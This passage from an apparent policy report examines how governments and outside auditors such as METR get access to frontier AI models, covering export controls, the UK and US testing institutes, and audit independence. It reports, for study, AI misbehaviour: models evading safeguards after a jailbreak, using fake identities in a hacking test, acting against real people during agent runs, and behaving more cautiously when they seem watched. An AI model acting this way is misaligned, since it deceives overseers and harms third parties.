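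Critics told the Associated Press they feared that political staff might change or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring CAISI more attention and money. The second group has a reasonable argument, given the export-control decision, because CAISI's independence is of little use if nobody with power reads its results. Kratsios has also said CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but CAISI no longer publishes assessments of American models, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

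AISI is close to politicians too. Jade Leung, its former chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister, and in September she became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). Ministers can therefore hear about a finding quickly. AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The letter warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham responded with four principles, including telling governments and the public about risks, reporting incidents rapidly, and letting independent experts check developers' work.

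That response was fast, but the principles don't bind any company. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government had also announced plans in October to change the law and improve its response to AI incidents. For now, AISI depends on developers' goodwill.

Parliament has had more trouble reaching AISI than the prime minister has. In a letter of 7 September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Burnham chose to publish the November letter. If he had kept it private, MPs could not have asked for it without knowing it existed.

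### Staff who used to work for the companies

Few people outside frontier developers know how to test a frontier model, so governments hire from the companies they are supposed to check. Leung once led the governance team at OpenAI. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. These people know where to look for problems, but they may also trust former colleagues too readily or go easy on a company that might hire them later.

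Khan considers this movement close to unavoidable and suggests familiar protections, such as keeping officials out of decisions about former employers and making them wait before they take a job in industry. These protections also make it harder to recruit experts. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026, so a stake worth $100,000 at the earlier price could have grown to about $22 million, before allowing for dilution from new shares. Some experts would refuse a government job if it meant selling such a stake. A long ban on returning to industry would deter more, since government already pays much less.

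Barring anyone who has worked for a developer would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also rule out most of the candidates. Burns's case suggests another danger, that a government might reject a qualified person because it dislikes a particular company. It would help if governments published their conflict-of-interest rules, and the reason whenever an official steps aside from a case, so that outsiders could tell a proper precaution from a political decision.

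Companies can also influence the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would work with developers on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, and would rely partly on measurements the developers supplied. Whoever designs such a test largely determines what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have independent experts check them, and keep the final say. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so publishing its methods would be difficult.

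### Does capacity have to come first?

A supporter of confidential disclosure could reply that governments learn to handle this information by receiving it. Testers can't practise on models they have never seen, and ministers are unlikely to fund a laboratory that has nothing to test. AISI's record supports this. It has tested successive models since 2023, it now finds serious gaps in all of them, and the Treasury has just given it more money. This is also a reason for companies to tell AISI more, since The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how leading models are trained. AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, so it may learn something about training, but probably not the details.

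CAISI's experience is less encouraging. Its agreements with developers gave its staff access and practice over dozens of evaluations, but its regular budget is still $10 million and its results apparently have little influence.

OpenAI's proposal would build up CAISI before making its tests compulsory. Khan worries that Congress might take the easier step first and cancel the state laws, leaving developers with neither working state rules nor a capable federal tester. It would be safer to keep the state laws in force until CAISI had shown that it could test models on time. A developer that has told only a small, overstretched agency about a danger shouldn't assume that anyone is dealing with it. If the agency hasn't responded by an agreed date, the developer could warn the people who need to act, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

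## Which governments get early access to new models

AISI has the staff and money to test a frontier model, but only developers can give it access to one. When a company briefs officials privately instead of publishing a finding for every government to read on the same day, somebody has to decide which countries to include, and the others find out later or not at all. American companies mostly made that decision themselves in early 2026, but by the autumn the White House was making much of it for them.

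### Testing a model and using it for defence

Governments want early access for two purposes. One is to let a testing agency learn how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards hold. The agency needs a version without safeguards, often for only a few weeks. The other is to let banks and power companies, like the trusted partners in the American framework, find and fix flaws in their own software. They need the model for longer, along with staff to make the repairs.

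Neither kind of access replaces the other. Testers can warn a country's hospitals that a dangerous model is coming, but the hospitals still won't know where the flaws in their software are. A bank can use its access to fix its own systems and still not know whether the model's safeguards would stop a criminal.

### Europe and Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes an inner circle of 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* counts the US government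 among the model's users. AISI tested the model and published its results within a week of the announcement.

Most European governments had neither kind of access. Politico spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was even talking to Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the BSI learned something about how the model worked from these talks but could not test it. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reports that by mid-May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access.

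On 6 May, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that her office's analysis had found "significant capabilities" in Mythos (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Since the office could not run the model, it presumably relied on what Anthropic and AISI had published.

OpenAI, by contrast, offered ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, its most advanced model for security work, to the Commission, European businesses and national governments in May, along with briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said that companies like his "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer made OpenAI look more helpful than Anthropic, its main competitor, though the comparison was not entirely fair because, according to Schaefer, Washington opposed wider access to Mythos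 on security grounds.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026), and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that the first partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, which gives some idea of what defenders without the model were missing.

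The EU seemed about to get access too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing. A day later, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access. Glasswing is a programme for defenders, so ENISA's membership would not have given the AI Office, a separate body, a version to test.

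### The June export directive

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) points out that these included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

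The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. The researchers had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreigners could get elsewhere almost everything the directive denied them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it says CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

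The directive left some users with access to the older Mythos Preview. Cisco and Dragos, an American industrial security company, told Bloomberg that they still had it. ENISA learned that it would not get access after all. The Next Web points out that the directive apparently didn't specify which Glasswing members could keep the preview. Anthropic therefore seems to have decided case by case, and it did not publish its criteria.

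On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, a number reported by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, the general product, returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for the approved American organisations, so European defenders still had to wait for the version meant for them while Anthropic kept negotiating with the government over foreign partners.

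The government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

### Washington's request to test first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved American organisations but did not give AISI access. American bodies similar to AISI did receive it, according to a Financial Times report cited by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), Anthropic gave no reason and did not connect the decision with AISI's finding in July that Mythos 5 had used fake identities during a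 hacking test.

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. An official told Politico this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If the policy already applied in April, it can't have delayed AISI for long, because AISI published its results on Mythos Preview soon after the announcement.

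Anthropic appears to have complied. When it launched Mythos 5.1, it had said it was working with the government to bring in domestic and foreign partners "as quickly as possible", and it declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so its response is less clear. On 22 September, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly reports that AISI would not get these to test either. Once a model is on sale, AISI can use the same version as any customer, but it still needs the developer's help to get one without safeguards.

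The British government reacted mildly in public. An official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied Washington privately, according to a Telegraph report cited by Butcher. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

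Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But AISI had already missed the launch of Mythos 5.1, so its gap in access to Anthropic's most capable models was at least 40 days.

AISI's access seems to have resumed in practice. On 1 December it published tests of OpenAI's models with safeguards disabled, which it could hardly have run without the company's cooperation. AISI still has no legal right to any model. The day after the reversal, Narayan promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". However, the legal change that Butcher describes would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, and would not require developers to give AISI their models.

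### What decides who gets access

In spring 2026, early access depended mostly on what companies chose to do. Anthropic gave its model to AISI but withheld it from the EU's AI Office, while OpenAI offered the EU access to its model. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Politico he was deeply concerned that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle these risks. Even if a company chooses well, the countries it leaves out have no one to appeal to.

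Since then the US government has taken more control. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI need official approval for their lists of early users. A White House official replied that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. The June directive gave companies good reason to treat a request as an order, even if the decisions may formally be theirs. Bove adds that Anthropic's chief executive had reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

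A regulator can instead use legal powers to get access, as the AI Office has been able to do since 2 August. In May a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos after that date "if needed". There is no public sign that the AI Office has used its powers to obtain Mythos or any other model, though it might have done so confidentially.

It was also doubtful that those powers covered Mythos Preview. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. But EU guidelines count some internal use as putting a model on the market, such as use that is essential to a service the company offers in the EU. The AI Office has a better case with Mythos 5, because Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, has been on sale worldwide since July.

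Even a clear legal right to access a model can fail if another government gives the company a conflicting order. If the United States had kept its June directive in force and the AI Office had demanded access to Mythos 5 in August, Anthropic could not have let European officials use the model without breaking American rules. The EU could have fined Anthropic or stopped it from selling the model in Europe, but neither penalty would have let those officials test it.

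Technical skill helps explain why AISI got access when others didn't. By April it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch, according to The Decoder. The AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to hire experts and fill senior posts. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity". A newer agency can't easily build a testing record if companies give models only to agencies that already have one. Skill alone doesn't secure access, since AISI was no less capable in September than in April.

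The last consideration is whether the recipient can keep a model under control. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes the institute's own accident in July, in which agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had disabled some of the safety filters. Its security staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI published an account a week later.

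A company might reasonably want better controls at AISI before sending it another model, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar accidents that summer. Models may also be easier to steal from the developers than from AISI. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models.

### Japan, India and countries without a testing body

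Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes a list, which the Financial Times got from an unnamed source, of 14 countries in Anthropic's June expansion. The list includes Japan, India, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Korea and eight European countries. It has no countries in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, but it is missing at least two countries, because Anthropic gave a total of more than 15.

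Organisations in Japan and India were therefore due to get Mythos Preview for defence, but this didn't give their governments a version to test. Japan is one of ten countries besides Britain that have a testing institute, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but having an institute doesn't guarantee access. France has one too, and no report from April mentions it testing Mythos. When Mythos 5 became available again at the end of June, Japanese and Indian partners had to wait, like other foreigners.

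A country with no testers of its own depends on what others publish, such as AISI's results and advice. It can also use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, to test models already on sale, but this takes staff and comes after the release. CAISI has published no assessment of an American model since June, so AISI is one of the few government bodies that can tell such a country about new American models. The September request therefore risked depriving many governments besides Britain's of a warning.

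### What limiting access gains and costs

The usual argument for a short list is that every extra recipient might leak something, such as a login, an attack method or a flaw that nobody has fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each recipient has a 1% chance of a leak that helps attackers, and that one leak doesn't make another more likely. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

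1 − 0.99ⁿ

Adding ten recipients raises the chance from 2% to 11% if there were two before, but only from 87% to 88% if there were 200. The argument is therefore reasonable while a developer and one or two agencies are still working out what a model can do, but it was a weak reason to exclude a few European agencies in June, when Glasswing was growing to about 200 organisations. The actual risks would differ between recipients, because a tester may hold a version without safeguards, and an agency that conducts its own hacking may want to keep any flaws it finds.

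Restricting access can also reward governments that prepare. Britain built a capable institute, the institute got models, and other countries copied it. Some security professionals also favour a short list for defensive reasons. In IT Pro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Mike Britton of the security firm Abnormal AI called the release of Mythos to approved American organisations "actually the right model". But governments will see less reason to invest in testers if Washington can cut off their access regardless of their skill.

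Restricted access leaves some organisations unable to use the model to protect themselves. Leading American banks had access to Mythos in May, but European banks, many of which run old and closely connected software, did not. Excluded countries still benefit somewhat from Glasswing, because when a partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer. But nobody in the programme will fix software that a foreign bank or tax office wrote for itself. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, told members of the European Parliament that companies were successfully using less sophisticated models to patch their systems, so the gap was serious but not a "doomsday".

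Access can become a bargaining tool even without an explicit demand. After the June directive, Anthropic promised the US government more early access, dedicated staff and computing power. There is no public evidence that Washington asked Britain for anything in return for restoring AISI's access. But the two governments disagree about how strictly to regulate AI companies, and British ministers now know that they could lose access to new models in a dispute. So far this hasn't stopped them from speaking out. When news of the reversal broke, Narayan was preparing to say that AI companies could not regulate themselves.

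The same pressure gives other countries a reason to seek other suppliers. A cybersecurity executive told IT Pro that in June the Chinese company 360 Security Technology had launched a platform resembling Mythos. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". If European organisations switch to Chinese or open models, the United States will have less influence over how they use AI, and a ban on American exports will protect it less.

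Much of this conflict comes from treating access for testing a model the same as access for using it. The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners got new models. That is a reason to delay giving foreign organisations a tool that finds flaws in software Americans also use, but a weaker reason to delay access for AISI, which can measure a model's hacking ability on practice networks without revealing flaws in real American systems.

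The delay also matters more for testing. In the earlier example, the US review runs from 2 May to 1 June. If AISI needs two weeks and has to wait for that review to end, it finishes in mid-June, when the first trusted partners already have the model. If both start on 2 May, AISI finishes on 16 May, and the developer has two weeks to fix any problems AISI found.

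## Outside auditors as a channel between companies and the public

A government that wants to test a model before its release needs the developer's help, and sometimes another government's permission. Outside auditors give the public another way to learn about evidence it can't see, by reading a company's confidential material and publishing a judgement that leaves out the secrets. Shareholders similarly rely on accountants to check a company's books, which few shareholders see themselves.

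*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. In January 2026, it found that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. By that autumn, Anthropic had begun to give outsiders access to such information.

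### What makes an auditor's approval informative

An approval tells readers little if the auditor would have approved almost anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 risk reports by AI companies seriously understate the danger. A good auditor approves all 80 accurate reports and catches 16 of the 20 misleading ones, so it approves 84 in total, of which 4 are misleading. A reader who sees an approval can therefore put the chance that the report is misleading at

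4 ÷ 84 ≈ 5%

compared with 20% before the audit. If a friendlier auditor catches only 6 of the 20, the chance is 14 ÷ 94, or about 15%, and the audit has barely helped.

Auditors may be more lenient if the company chooses and pays them. A company could also hire several auditors in private and publish only a favourable opinion. If three good auditors each have a 20% chance of approving a misleading report and err independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The chance that an approved report is misleading then rises from 5% to 11%. Requiring companies to name every auditor they hire would prevent this. A regulator could also choose the auditor and bill the company.

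An auditor who reads only the company's own report can find mistakes in its reasoning but may not notice what the company left out. Finding omissions usually requires access to staff, internal records and the models themselves.

The company will want to remove secrets from the auditor's report. If it can also veto publication, readers may never see the 16 warnings in the example, and they won't know anything is missing unless they know that an audit took place. The company will find it harder to hide bad news if the auditor is allowed to say that the company removed something and whether it mattered, as METR did in its report on February and March.

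Finally, somebody has to act on the findings. A company's board can order changes quickly but may prefer to keep the findings quiet.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted *Risk Report* covering the period up to 15 July. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

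The reviewers based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and say they changed none of their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

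The reason for the low rating matters to anyone planning ahead. Suppose a bank wants to let Anthropic's next model approve payments. If good monitoring keeps the current model's risk low, the bank can hope the same monitoring will work on the next one. If the risk is low because the current model isn't capable enough to do much damage, the next one may be more dangerous, and the bank can learn little about it from the rating.

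### What readers of the public version would have believed

Readers of only the public version would also have learned that the risk was rated low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that this was less reassuring than Anthropic's February rating of "very low".

The reader would probably have given Anthropic's precautions more of the credit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misbehaviour. A long appendix describes how the company monitors its models. The reader could not have learned from the report that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse.

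In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged, among other limitations, that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed and might realise more often that they were being tested. It also disclosed a serious lapse. According to The Next Web, the classifiers meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have simply redacted whatever embarrassed it. But readers could not have known whether the withheld examples of monitoring were embarrassing, dangerous or both, and METR at least told them which conclusion the examples supported.

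In the spring, METR had also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, the danger that a model could do research and development without people. It found that Anthropic had relied heavily on a small staff survey and had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The most useful part of the review was this assessment of the evidence, which a bare statement of agreement would have left out.

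### More access, more redactions

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to be publicly accountable without publishing dangerous or commercially sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. It says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

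The first results came out on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

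The lightweight October review had no redactions, while the assessment based on far more access had many. An auditor who sees more secrets has more that the company will want to remove, so although deeper access improves the auditor's judgement, it doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence.

The reason Anthropic gave is also hard for readers to assess. Helping rivals build powerful AI faster could be dangerous and would certainly cost Anthropic money, so the same redaction serves both the public and the company. METR did what it could by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it says some redactions were hard even to describe. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, which means readers have to rely most on METR's judgement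 where the evidence is least clear.

The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another part of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A disagreement between METR and Anthropic shows how careful wording can hide information from the public. Anthropic's public report said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that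 one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was true by Anthropic's own estimate. But a reader could have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and could not have learned otherwise until someone with access to the private figure published it.

### The White House accord

Anthropic also had a political reason to work with outside evaluators. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

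1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

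The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic should each hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting. Anthropic has probably met the auditor requirement already, since the accord accepts an evaluator and METR is working in Anthropic's offices.

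Under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board committee. None of the layers requires the company to send them to the government or publish them. A company could therefore comply fully with the accord while the public learned only that it had hired an auditor.

Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline. METR's October review covered one section of an Anthropic report and came out more than nine weeks after the report was published. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board meetings planned for January, so most of those meetings will probably have no findings to discuss.

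The accord has no legal penalty for missing a deadline. Semafor called it "nonbinding," as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Trump said it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. The White House could still apply pressure in other ways, as it did with export controls in June. California's SB 53 might also help, since the state's attorney general could sue under it if a large developer wrote the audit into its published framework and then skipped it.

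### Making audits compulsory

The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law, and Congress already had a bill that would do some of this. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces the bill to the frontier AI section of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

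Supporters hope that this will create a new industry. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that he wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could reward auditors who find better ways to test models. If developers choose their own auditors, it could also reward leniency, especially in a market this small. An auditor with three of the six signatories as clients would lose a third of its business if it offended one of them. Accountability is therefore important, because an auditor that had to pay for harm it carelessly missed would have a reason to be strict.

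OpenAI's plan for a federal law assumes a new industry of private assessors. Khan doubts that private auditors are the best choice when there are only about five frontier developers to assess, and thinks a government body could be faster and more independent. That body would need enough staff and money, which CAISI doesn't have at present.

The table compares four arrangements, two of them already agreed or under way, one enacted and one proposed.

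| | Who checks | Who gets the findings | What the public gets | Can the checker stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic and the public | METR's conclusions, with redactions and a description of important ones | No |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator hired by the company | A committee of the company's board | Nothing required | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | An auditor hired by the company | The company; the state gets a redacted copy | A summary and a redacted report | No |
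| OpenAI's June proposal | CAISI | The developer | The findings and the developer's response | No |

A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models. Audits would matter more under such a law because officials could act on a bad result. Companies would then have more reason to influence auditors, and auditors might hesitate to issue a warning that could cost a client billions of dollars.

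### Can auditors stay independent?

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks METR as an organisation would probably have to withdraw if its staff had to be as independent as accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

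Outside auditors lack the authority of bank examiners, whom a bank can't dismiss. Anthropic could end METR's access, for example. Doing so after a bad review would draw public criticism, but Anthropic could also give later evaluators a little less access each time, and few people outside the company would notice.

The worry about closeness is harder to judge from the results. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, in October (when Anthropic could have vetoed the review) and again in November, which is more criticism than one would expect from a captured auditor. But METR also agreed with Anthropic in all three reviews that the risk was low or very low. This could mean that Anthropic was right or that METR gave it the benefit of the doubt, and only someone else with the same access could determine which.

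Auditors who work inside a company may find it harder to stay independent. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

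But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Auditors who have long conversations with a company's staff will probably get to know them. Rotating the audit team every year or so would help, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works. There may also be too few qualified people, since Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team.

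Amodei said that Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged and security-sensitive information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. An auditor's report could contain a working attack, so Chiodo goes too far in saying that reserving any right to redact in a first proposal means "you've already lost the game". Edwards objects more convincingly that decisions about redactions will be political and commercial rather than technical. Anthropic made its first large set of redactions to avoid helping other developers, which supports Edwards's point.

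### Can auditors measure what they need to?

Even a perfectly independent auditor could get the wrong answer, because models may respond differently to different users. In August, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects on the models' behavior were small on average, but Krywko reports that answers tended to be more cautious, and reasoning longer and more critical, when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company.

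Embedded evaluators in particular may see a model's more careful behaviour. A METR employee who uses Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, for example, may look to a model much like Anthropic's own staff. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer ones don't, so an auditor can no longer check for this by reading the reasoning. Chiodo suggests sampling what models do when they don't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling past behaviour doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor could sample past behaviour and also try to anticipate new problems, but neither method would reliably reveal a model that behaved well until it had an unusual opportunity to misbehave.

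Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. An accountant can check whether a company has $10 million in the bank, but there is no agreed way to check whether a model would try to escape human control if it could.

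Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, who look for new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and researchers with no stake in the industry could form their own opinions. People could also judge the evaluators, which is difficult if evaluators publish only a verdict. In the Hugging Face investigation, Cotra and her colleagues described their methods but did not share their prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

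Six weeks after she wrote this, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's assessment. That evidence concerned the company's research methods and speed, where trade secrets are hardest to separate from safety information, so investigations of accidents may need less redaction. Where a company has good reason to redact, it could let a second evaluator, or a body such as AISI, read the unredacted assessment and publish whether it agrees with the first evaluator. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would no longer depend on one organisation's interpretation.
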